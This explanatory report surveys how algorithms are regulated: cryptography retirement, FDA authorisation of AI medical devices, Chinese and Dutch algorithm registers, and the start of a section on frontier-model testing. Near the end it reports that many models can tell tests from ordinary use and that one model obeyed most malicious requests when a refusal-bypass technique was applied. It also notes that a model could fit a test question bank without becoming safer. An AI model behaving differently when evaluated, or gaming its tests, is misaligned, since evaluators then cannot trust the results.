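The two AI companies had planned to take several years, and they can change their own systems without waiting for many others. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that, according to NIST, past transitions took 10 to 20 years, partly because an organisation cannot switch until its suppliers' products support the new methods. The federal dates were set with quantum computers in mind, and nobody has yet built one that can break these algorithms. Valsorda suspects that the undisclosed attack works on ordinary computers. If so, the timetable should no longer be based on when a quantum computer arrives.

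Retiring an algorithm does not protect messages that an adversary has already copied. Suppose an agency's records must stay secret for ten years, and it uses the old algorithm until the end of 2030. The last records then need protection until the end of 2040. If a practical attack appears at the end of 2032, an adversary who stored the traffic could read records from 2023 to 2030 before their secrecy was due to end. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Retiring a signature algorithm in time does solve the problem, because a forged signature is harmful only while someone still accepts the algorithm.

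If NIST immediately removed a weakened algorithm from its list, agencies would have to switch off services or break the rules by running them until validated replacements arrived. NIST has moved slowly even when a weakness was well known. Chinese researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, an algorithm for computing digests, in 2005, and another team produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017. NIST had already barred SHA-1 from most new signatures years earlier when, in 2022, it gave users until the end of 2030 to phase it out completely.

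An approved list is more useful when products already support alternative algorithms on it. Estonia learned at the end of August 2017 that the Infineon fault affected about 750,000 of its identity cards. The chips could also use elliptic curves, so the government offered a remote update and suspended the old certificates in early November. If the cards had supported only RSA, the government would have had to replace them.

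NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and keeping operations going. This ability depends heavily on what people buy now. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The NSA gave this advice a month before the 1 January deadline for its own set of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

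The Cryptography Incident Review Group also recommends hybrids, which combine algorithms with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. It wants NIST to standardise a more diverse set of algorithms, even if some are less efficient. These measures would have helped protect against an attack on any single family, but they also mean more code to write and more modules to validate. NIST cautions that hybrids add complexity, cost and security risks. It had only recently tested its first post-quantum module when its official spoke to CyberScoop about the validation queue. If every agency follows the advice to hurry, that queue could delay the replacements.

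Secrecy makes the list less useful as a warning. Naming the weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look, which is a good reason for a short delay. But users who don't know which algorithm is affected can't decide what to replace first, and after Dual_EC many cryptographers are reluctant to trust the NSA's assurances. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST speaking publicly for the government. The NSA seems to be moving toward more secrecy. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency had already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings.

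Agencies can do some preparation without knowing the secret, such as finding out where they use each algorithm, which they need to know before they can replace it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that none of the 24 agencies it reviewed had fully carried out three basic preparations for the switch, partly because of gaps in their inventories of systems.

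## Authorised AI medical devices and changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a company normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an AI medical device. As with a validated cryptographic module, the authorisation covers one version, and a significant change usually needs a new application. Makers can avoid some of these applications by asking the FDA to authorise future changes together with the device. They specify what they will change and which tests the new version must pass.

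### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The FDA has no separate process for AI. It sorts all devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, describes the main routes:

- 510(k) clearance: the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.
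- De Novo classification: this is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but are not in the highest risk class. In 2018 the FDA used it for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reviewing the image. A device authorised this way can become a predicate for others.
- Premarket approval: makers of the riskiest devices must submit clinical investigations of safety and effectiveness.

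The evidence is mostly about performance. The maker of a program that looks for tumours might run it on scans with known diagnoses and report the program's sensitivity (the share of patients with a tumour that it flags) and specificity (the share of patients without one that it clears). The FDA also receives documents about the software's design and testing, but does not normally ask for the source code.

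The agency's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and the most recent decision listed was dated 29 June, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Independent trackers cited by IntuitionLabs had counted 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025. Laurent counted 1,553 entries with 510(k) clearance (96%), 40 from De Novo requests and 21 with premarket approval.

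Every device on the FDA's list is authorised, but some authorised devices may be missing from it. The FDA compiles the list by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. It also doesn't update the list on a fixed schedule. Lenz (2025) points out in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the agency made no updates between September 2024 and July 2025. To find out whether a product is authorised, a hospital has to search the agency's main databases.

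### How an authorised device goes out of date

A device that kept learning from its patients could drift from the version the FDA reviewed. Makers therefore generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI. But a locked model can become less useful when the patient population changes.

Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. It flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so 47% of its alarms are right. If the hospital then starts screening healthier people, of whom only 20 in 1,000 have the disease, the unchanged program flags 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980, so only 14% of its alarms are right.

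Sensitivity and specificity can also fall, for instance when a hospital buys a different scanner. The FDA could easily miss this, because no one has to report a gradual decline to its adverse event database.

Retraining the model on recent patients might restore its accuracy, but it also creates a new version.

### What a change control plan must contain

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024, followed by an updated version in August 2025. In a webinar on the first version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that a plan is optional and has three parts:

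1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, and states whether it will happen automatically and whether every user will get it.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage its data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. Each change needs its own tests, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the unmodified device.

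Suitable changes include retraining on more data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the original patients. The device must keep its intended use.

FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model for speed as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A version that works 20% faster and is just as accurate needs no new application. The maker has to apply again if it also wants doctors to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, which the plan doesn't mention. A planned change that fails its tests, or that the maker tests by another method, also falls outside the plan and will usually need a new application.

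The FDA approves the test in advance, and the maker then runs it and files the result in its own records. The agency also recommends that the maker describe each update and the device's current performance in the labelling, so users can see what has changed.

A maker can include only the changes it foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026), which examines a plan to adopt the same mechanism in European device law, notes that developers of innovative devices often cannot foresee their changes when they apply.

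### An update to a lung scan program

The Californian company IMVARIA updated Fibresolve under a plan agreed in advance. The software analyses chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from about 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised the first version through the De Novo route in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out. If that information is missing, the software uses the first version.

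The new version had to meet the same minimum standards as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be "non-inferior", meaning the test had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

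| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Cleared, of 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because the lower ends of both intervals are well above −10. Both intervals include zero, so the improvement may be due to chance.

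The update would also have passed if the results had been reversed, so that it missed three more patients with the disease and wrongly flagged three more without it. The difference in sensitivity would have been −3.6 points, with an interval from −9.1 to +1.2, which still excludes a loss of 10. These tests guard against a large loss of accuracy, but an update with a small loss can still pass. Small losses could add up if the maker compared each update only with the one before. Comparing every version with the original device, as the FDA recommends, helps to prevent this.

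Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but the cases date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how well either version works on current patients. A company that judged successive updates on the same patients might also gradually fit its software to them, although IMVARIA trained version 2 on other people's scans.

Few authorised AI devices have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those 43, 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for, including a plan for notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. This second sample probably left out many of that year's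 devices, since Dabek's team counted an average of about 265 a year. Dabek and colleagues couldn't say why so few makers use these plans.

### What authorisation guarantees

A device can be authorised without evidence that it improves patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device on the market by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed trials that don't name the product, but missed trials are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

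Many devices lack even a clinical test of accuracy. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined 903 devices. Makers had reported clinical performance studies for 55.9% of them, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. For almost a quarter, the maker said it had done none. The 510(k) route helps explain this, since it requires equivalence to a predicate, which may itself have had little testing. Lunde argues that gaps in the evidence can pass down a chain of devices this way.

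*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. An American recall doesn't always take a device out of use, because the maker may be able to correct it with a software update.

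Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. In the 903-device study, devices with a reported clinical study were also recalled less often. They made up only 13 of the 43 recalled devices, and their recall rate works out to about 2.6%, compared with 7.5% for the rest. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study from June 2026, also identified missing information on clinical performance as one of the strongest risk factors for recall.

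These findings don't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, a larger difference than for validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, but a company with more customers is also more likely to hear about a fault. A device with no recalls may have faults that nobody has looked for. Still, the early timing of the recalls is hard to reconcile with a thorough check before sale. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

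### The Epic sepsis model

Some medical algorithms have been used in patient care without authorisation. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had not reviewed it and outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

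*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers needed only the model's scores and the patients' records. They measured the chance that a random patient with sepsis had a higher score than a random patient without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

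Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the threshold before using the model. A different threshold would have changed the numbers of missed cases and false alarms, but not the 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Differences in patients and in the definition of sepsis may account for part of the gap, which is a reason for each hospital to test a model on its own patients. Queries about invented patients, like those GPT-6 Astra used to find planted flaws in stroke models, would not have measured how often the alerts in Michigan were right.

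In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model scored 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent performance came from information that existed because doctors already suspected an infection.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. That September, the FDA published guidance that treated software for predicting sepsis as a medical device, and in April 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo route. A federal rule of December 2023 required developers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about how their predictive tools work and were tested. Two years later the government proposed dropping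 that requirement.

### Andrew Tutt's "FDA for Algorithms"

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency to oversee complex algorithms in every field. He compared these algorithms with drugs, which doctors also use without fully understanding how they work, and whose harms can be hard to predict or trace to their cause. Lawsuits come only after the damage, and courts may struggle to decide who was responsible when a system behaved in ways its programmers could not foresee.

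Tutt's proposed agency would set standards for classifying, designing and testing algorithms, and could require companies to disclose information about them. For the most dangerous uses, it could keep an algorithm off the market until trials had shown that it was safe and effective. Tutt also sketched a scale of complexity, from fully predictable software to systems that improve themselves, so that simple programs would be exempt from the strictest rules.

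One objection is that algorithms have too little in common. Researchers in a drug trial can count recoveries and side effects, but a hiring tool, a car and a credit score need different tests, and agencies that know those fields already exist. Tutt thought that machine-learning expertise would be scarce and that scattering it among agencies would waste it. This supports having a shared technical staff, but that staff could advise existing regulators without becoming a licensing authority.

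Critics also worry that approval delays useful products and favours large companies that can afford the paperwork. Tutt proposed requiring approval only for dangerous uses, but the agency would have to identify those uses before anyone had much experience with them.

The FDA's record supports part of his case. The Epic model spread to hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers published a large test, and a review before sale might have revealed its weakness. But most AI devices that go through the FDA enter the market by comparison with an older product, often without a clinical study. A new agency that copied this 510(k) route would leave many algorithms about as poorly tested as they are now. The idea of review before sale has returned in proposals for government approval of frontier models.

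### Generative AI tools in 2026

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. A program that checks one kind of scan for one disease has a limited set of answers, which a tester can compare with known diagnoses, whereas a chatbot accepts almost any question and can answer the same one differently each time.

Some companies offer generative AI without FDA authorisation. In 2024, Dexcom added personal wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors and said it did not need to apply for authorisation. The FDA often leaves such software alone, and Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives weight logs and medication reminders as examples. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets participants sell their products without prior authorisation while they collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides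 cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. General-purpose chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, although many people consult them about their mental health.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about how it should treat generative AI devices. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper changes no policy. One idea in the paper is to assess a device somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with examinations followed by supervision. The maker would test the device on benchmarks before sale and monitor it afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* explains that the maker would repeat the same tests on a modified version, possibly under a change control plan.

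Many makers would build their devices on another company's model, which that company might update on its own schedule. A device could then change without its maker planning it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. This would help reviewers understand the model but would not by itself stop an unannounced update.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, welcomes this because it would save companies money and give the agency more evidence from real use, which old test data cannot replace. But patients would bear the risk while that evidence accumulated, and many recalls of existing AI devices happen in the first year.

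Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had arrived by early November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay treatment and discourage investment. The FDA has put AI among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

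## National algorithm registers in China and the Netherlands

In China, 868 generative AI services had registered with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, by the end of April 2026. A service that could influence public opinion must register before it opens to the public, and its provider must test its outputs first. The Dutch national register is only for disclosure. Public bodies describe their own algorithms in it and can keep using any they leave out.

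### How companies register in China

China began with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, the rules that took effect in March 2022 cover news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shops. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. Providers must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

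A company has ten working days after the service starts to file, so it may already be running the algorithm when it does. The company states the algorithm's type and purpose and submits its own risk assessment. The regulator published the first 30 filings, with short descriptions, in August 2022. This part of the Chinese system resembles a disclosure register, except that the law requires companies to file.

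The rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, work more like a licensing system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), they apply to services with the same power to shape opinion or mobilise people, and providers file through their local cyberspace authority. In practice, a provider waits for acceptance before launching the service publicly. A company that only builds an app on someone else's registered model has the lighter duty of registering the app locally.

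### The required output test

The current test comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers have a strong reason to follow it because one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration. Some companies that take the test, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

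The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | subverting state power, separatism, extremism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | disclosing trade secrets, infringing intellectual property | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
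| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | grossly inaccurate content, unhelpful content | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the question bank must contain at least 2,000. It must cover every language and kind of output the service offers, and the provider must update it at least once a month.

The output test has four parts:

1. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
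2. Software, such as a keyword search or a classifier, checks the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions, with the same pass mark.
3. Testers draw at least 300 questions from a separate bank of 500 or more that the model should refuse to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. Testers draw at least 300 questions from another bank of 500 or more that the model should answer. It may refuse no more than 5%.

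A chatbot that declined to discuss anything political would do well on the first three parts, but it could not pass the fourth, which must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" that the model has to answer. The other parts count "harming the national image" as a risk. The test therefore partly checks that the model observes Chinese censorship, but it also has aims that many other countries share, such as preventing discrimination and protecting privacy.

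Providers must also check their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass.

### What a passing model can still get wrong

A pass mark of 90% seems low for content that Chinese law forbids, since it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. One reason may be that the standard defines the model's content as its raw output, before any other processing. In the finished service, keyword filters and classifiers also screen what users type, and providers must warn users that they will suspend anyone who repeatedly enters forbidden material. A registered service may therefore give fewer bad answers in use than its model gave in the test.

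A model can fail every question on one subject and still pass on its average score, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on separatism, the minimum allowed. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave bad answers to every question on separatism and on two other risks with 50 questions each would fail about 75 questions. If it failed no others, it would score about 92.5%.

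The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions in the bank cover one risk, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. The model is allowed to answer up to 15 questions it should refuse, so it could answer every question on that risk and usually still pass, provided it refused nearly all the others.

The provider can also write the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but its testing rules do not require different questions for the final test. A model could learn to respond correctly to the questions in the bank without becoming much safer on others. Monthly updates reduce this problem if the new questions differ meaningfully from the old ones.

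### Registrations, waiting times and updates

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing in China, 446 of them that year, and 435 apps had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator then announced 48 services and 46 apps for January and February 2026, and 72 services and 49 apps for March and April. That makes 868 services and 530 apps, if none had left the list.

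Waiting times are harder to establish. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 registered models by then, about 27% of the national total, but companies elsewhere may wait longer. The average may also leave out the time companies spend preparing their applications.

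Two months is shorter than the 19 months that one version of OpenSSL waited for its American cryptography certificate, but it is still long for developers who release several versions a year. The standard therefore leaves most of the re-checking to them. After an "important" update, the provider must repeat the safety assessment in-house and keep the records, but the standard does not define "important" or require a new approval before the update is released. The 2022 rules on algorithm filing also require a provider to report changes to its filed information within ten working days.

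This gives a Chinese provider more freedom than an American device maker has under a change control plan, because the same general test applies to every change the provider makes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

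### Whether registered services behave as tested

The regulator's public lists name services and providers but don't give their test scores. An outside researcher who found that a chatbot now failed 15% of such questions therefore could not tell whether it had got worse, had been given easier questions in its official test, or had passed only by chance.

In September 2025 the US agency NIST published an evaluation of downloadable versions of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Chinese output test does not require testers to try such techniques, so a model could pass it without any cheating by the provider and still comply with malicious requests when someone uses one. NIST's result does not show how DeepSeek's chatbot behaves in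 China, because a downloaded model lacks the filters that a provider adds to its own service.

The regulator's 2026 enforcement campaign is better evidence that companies avoid registering than that registered services fail to behave as tested. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first stage of the campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. The register had only about 1,400 services and apps in April, so most of those products had no entry of their own, although officials may count several products under one registration.

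### How the Dutch register began

The Dutch register grew out of distrust of the government's own algorithms. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined personal data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, and the judges found that the law behind SyRI was too opaque to protect people's privacy. In January 2021 the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The privacy regulator found that the tax administration had used nationality in a discriminatory way, including in a model that selected applications for checks.

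Amsterdam and Helsinki both opened public algorithm registers in September 2020. Amsterdam's first entries included automated parking checks and a model that helped inspectors decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. A Dutch national register followed, partly in response to a motion by the opposition politician Jesse Klaver, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The ministry published some of its own algorithms there when the register started at the end of 2022, according to an earlier ministry letter.

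Ministers have repeatedly promised to fill the register but have not made it compulsory. In the 2025 letter, the junior minister, Eddie van Marum, told parliament that a legal duty was not yet appropriate. He preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check, and asked the government's internal auditors to examine the quality and completeness of the entries. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

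### What an entry contains

An entry describes an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data sources and risks, according to Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, a guide for people who help others deal with digital services. In the search results, the Algorithm Register gives a short summary of each. One from July 2025 reads, in essence:

- Purpose: helps front desk staff establish someone's identity by comparing the person's face with the photo on an identity document, to prevent look-alike fraud
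- Category: "Other algorithms"
- Impact assessment: "Field not filled in"
- Status: in use

A researcher can use the summary to work out what to ask about. Face comparison can wrongly reject the rightful owner of a document or accept a look-alike, and both error rates may differ between groups of people. But the summary includes neither rate, and because the impact assessment field is blank, a reader cannot tell whether the agency did the assessment.

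The categories are also puzzling. The register is mainly for "impactful" algorithms, and the same page of results puts five farmland-monitoring programs in that category, including one that detects mowing on grassland. All five entries mention a data protection assessment. The label may be right, since farmers can lose money if such a program makes a mistake, but it is hard to see why a tool that compares faces would have less impact.

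### How many algorithms are missing

The Dutch register had 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 675 at the start of 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), and 513 organisations were taking part. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. Maastricht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. As with New York employers that post no audit, an outsider can't tell whether a city with no entries uses no algorithms or has not declared them.

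The number of entries also depends on how agencies group their algorithms. The five farmland programs each have their own entry, but the tax administration combined some of its 39 algorithms, which left 35 entries.

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 national government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years. They reported 433 systems, of which only 22 (5%) were in the Dutch algorithm register.

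That percentage makes the register look worse than it was, because only 120 of the 433 systems were in use. Another 167 were continuing experiments, 141 had ended and the status of five was unknown. The auditors did not say how many of the 22 registered systems were in use, so the register covered at most 18% of the systems in use and lacked at least 98. Government policy required only impactful systems to be registered, and only by the end of 2025.

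The survey could also have missed systems. The organisations reported on themselves, the auditors did not check their answers, and the survey excluded military and national security uses. It covered only AI that learns from data, so it did not count simpler programs that apply fixed rules, like Spain's BOSCO.

Agencies had made no demonstrable risk assessment for 54% of the reported systems, which means many agencies could not have described the risks accurately in a register. The Algemene Rekenkamer also pointed out that agencies have an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because the EU's strictest rules then do not apply.

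Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, gave a harsher estimate in December 2024. It said that after two years agencies had published only 2% of the government's impactful algorithms, and that ministries accounted for 4% of the entries. The register held 675 entries a few weeks later. If all of them described impactful algorithms, the 2% figure would imply a total of about 34,000. Nobody has counted that many, so the estimate is less reliable than the auditors' survey.

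The Dutch register has gained entries, but they are still incomplete, according to an October 2026 article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* also reported that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot. This gap is serious because a city may know little about how a product it buys works, and the supplier may refuse to show the code.

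### Registers in Britain, New York and the EU

Britain has a similar register, with stricter rules for using it. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to publish a transparency record for each algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. Departments were slow to comply, and in March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January, although the standard for writing them dated from 2021.

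New York City has required its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, separately from its law on bias audits of hiring tools. In a follow-up report that the news outlet City & State covered in August 2026, the State Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and had only partly carried out the recommendations of a 2023 audit. Some of the city's risk assessments were voluntary. City officials replied that the latest annual report, from March, listed a record number of tools. Both claims can be true, since a list can grow while still missing many tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June, would assess the agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The budget gave it six positions, but the city had announced nothing further about its work.

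The EU's AI Act will require providers to register most kinds of high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing benefit claims, in an EU database before putting them on the market. Public bodies will also have to register their use of such systems. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, so the database will contain little before then.

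Providers will write their own entries in the EU database, as Dutch agencies do in their national register. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. In the Dutch survey, the police reported using 23 AI systems, more than any other organisation. Any of these that count as high-risk will not appear in the public part of the EU database.

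### What outsiders can do with a disclosure register

The main argument for a disclosure register is that people cannot question an algorithm they don't know about. ICTU's *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the Dutch interior ministry, says openness lets citizens, organisations and the media scrutinise the government and check that it obeys the law. Disclosure matters more for a government's internal systems than for the chatbots on China's list, which anyone with an account can test. Only a benefits agency can run cases through its own fraud model, but a researcher who finds that model in the register can at least request its test results or records of how it treated different groups.

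Waag's guide suggests a more ordinary use, looking up the algorithm that affected a particular client and reading what safeguards exist. It also cautions that visibility is useful only if people know how to use it. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) responds to a study of software that picks out files for closer inspection. The agencies in the study said that their decisions did not mention whether such software had played a part, though some were working on it. A person who receives a letter about an investigation may therefore never learn that there is an entry to look up.

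The same study found that agencies may not recognise all of their risk selection tools as such, because staff are unsure where ordinary sorting ends and profiling begins. Agencies could therefore leave some tools unregistered even if they were willing to declare everything. Compiling the list can help, since it forces an agency to ask what it uses. The study was small, and the ministry warns against generalising from it.

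Accurate entries also go out of date. About a third of the systems in the Court of Audit's survey had already ended, so a register that agencies do not maintain will soon contain many algorithms that nobody uses. The Dutch register shows when someone last changed an entry, which gives readers some warning. But an old date may mean either that the algorithm has stayed the same or that the agency has changed it without updating the description.

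A recent case at the Dutch agency that pays childcare benefits shows the uses and limits of a complete register. Since 2022 the agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may later have to repay large sums, so that it can offer them personal help in reporting changes to their income or household. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them. In May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that the information parents shared could be used against them, because staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, although the finance ministry had planned for the agency's algorithms to be registered that year.

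A register entry would have told parents that an algorithm had selected them, which they had good reason to want to know after the earlier scandal. But it might not have revealed the danger the auditors found. The agency could truthfully have said the algorithm was meant to help parents avoid debt, and output tests could have confirmed that it found the right families. Someone had to examine how the agency handled the notes to find out who could read them.

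## Testing frontier AI models before release

China requires providers to test a chatbot's answers before releasing it to the public. In Britain and the United States, government institutes and independent evaluators test frontier models mainly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and companies take part voluntarily. The American arrangement became less voluntary in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. The tests have also become harder to trust because many models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

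### What evaluators test for

The main government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Independent evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models.

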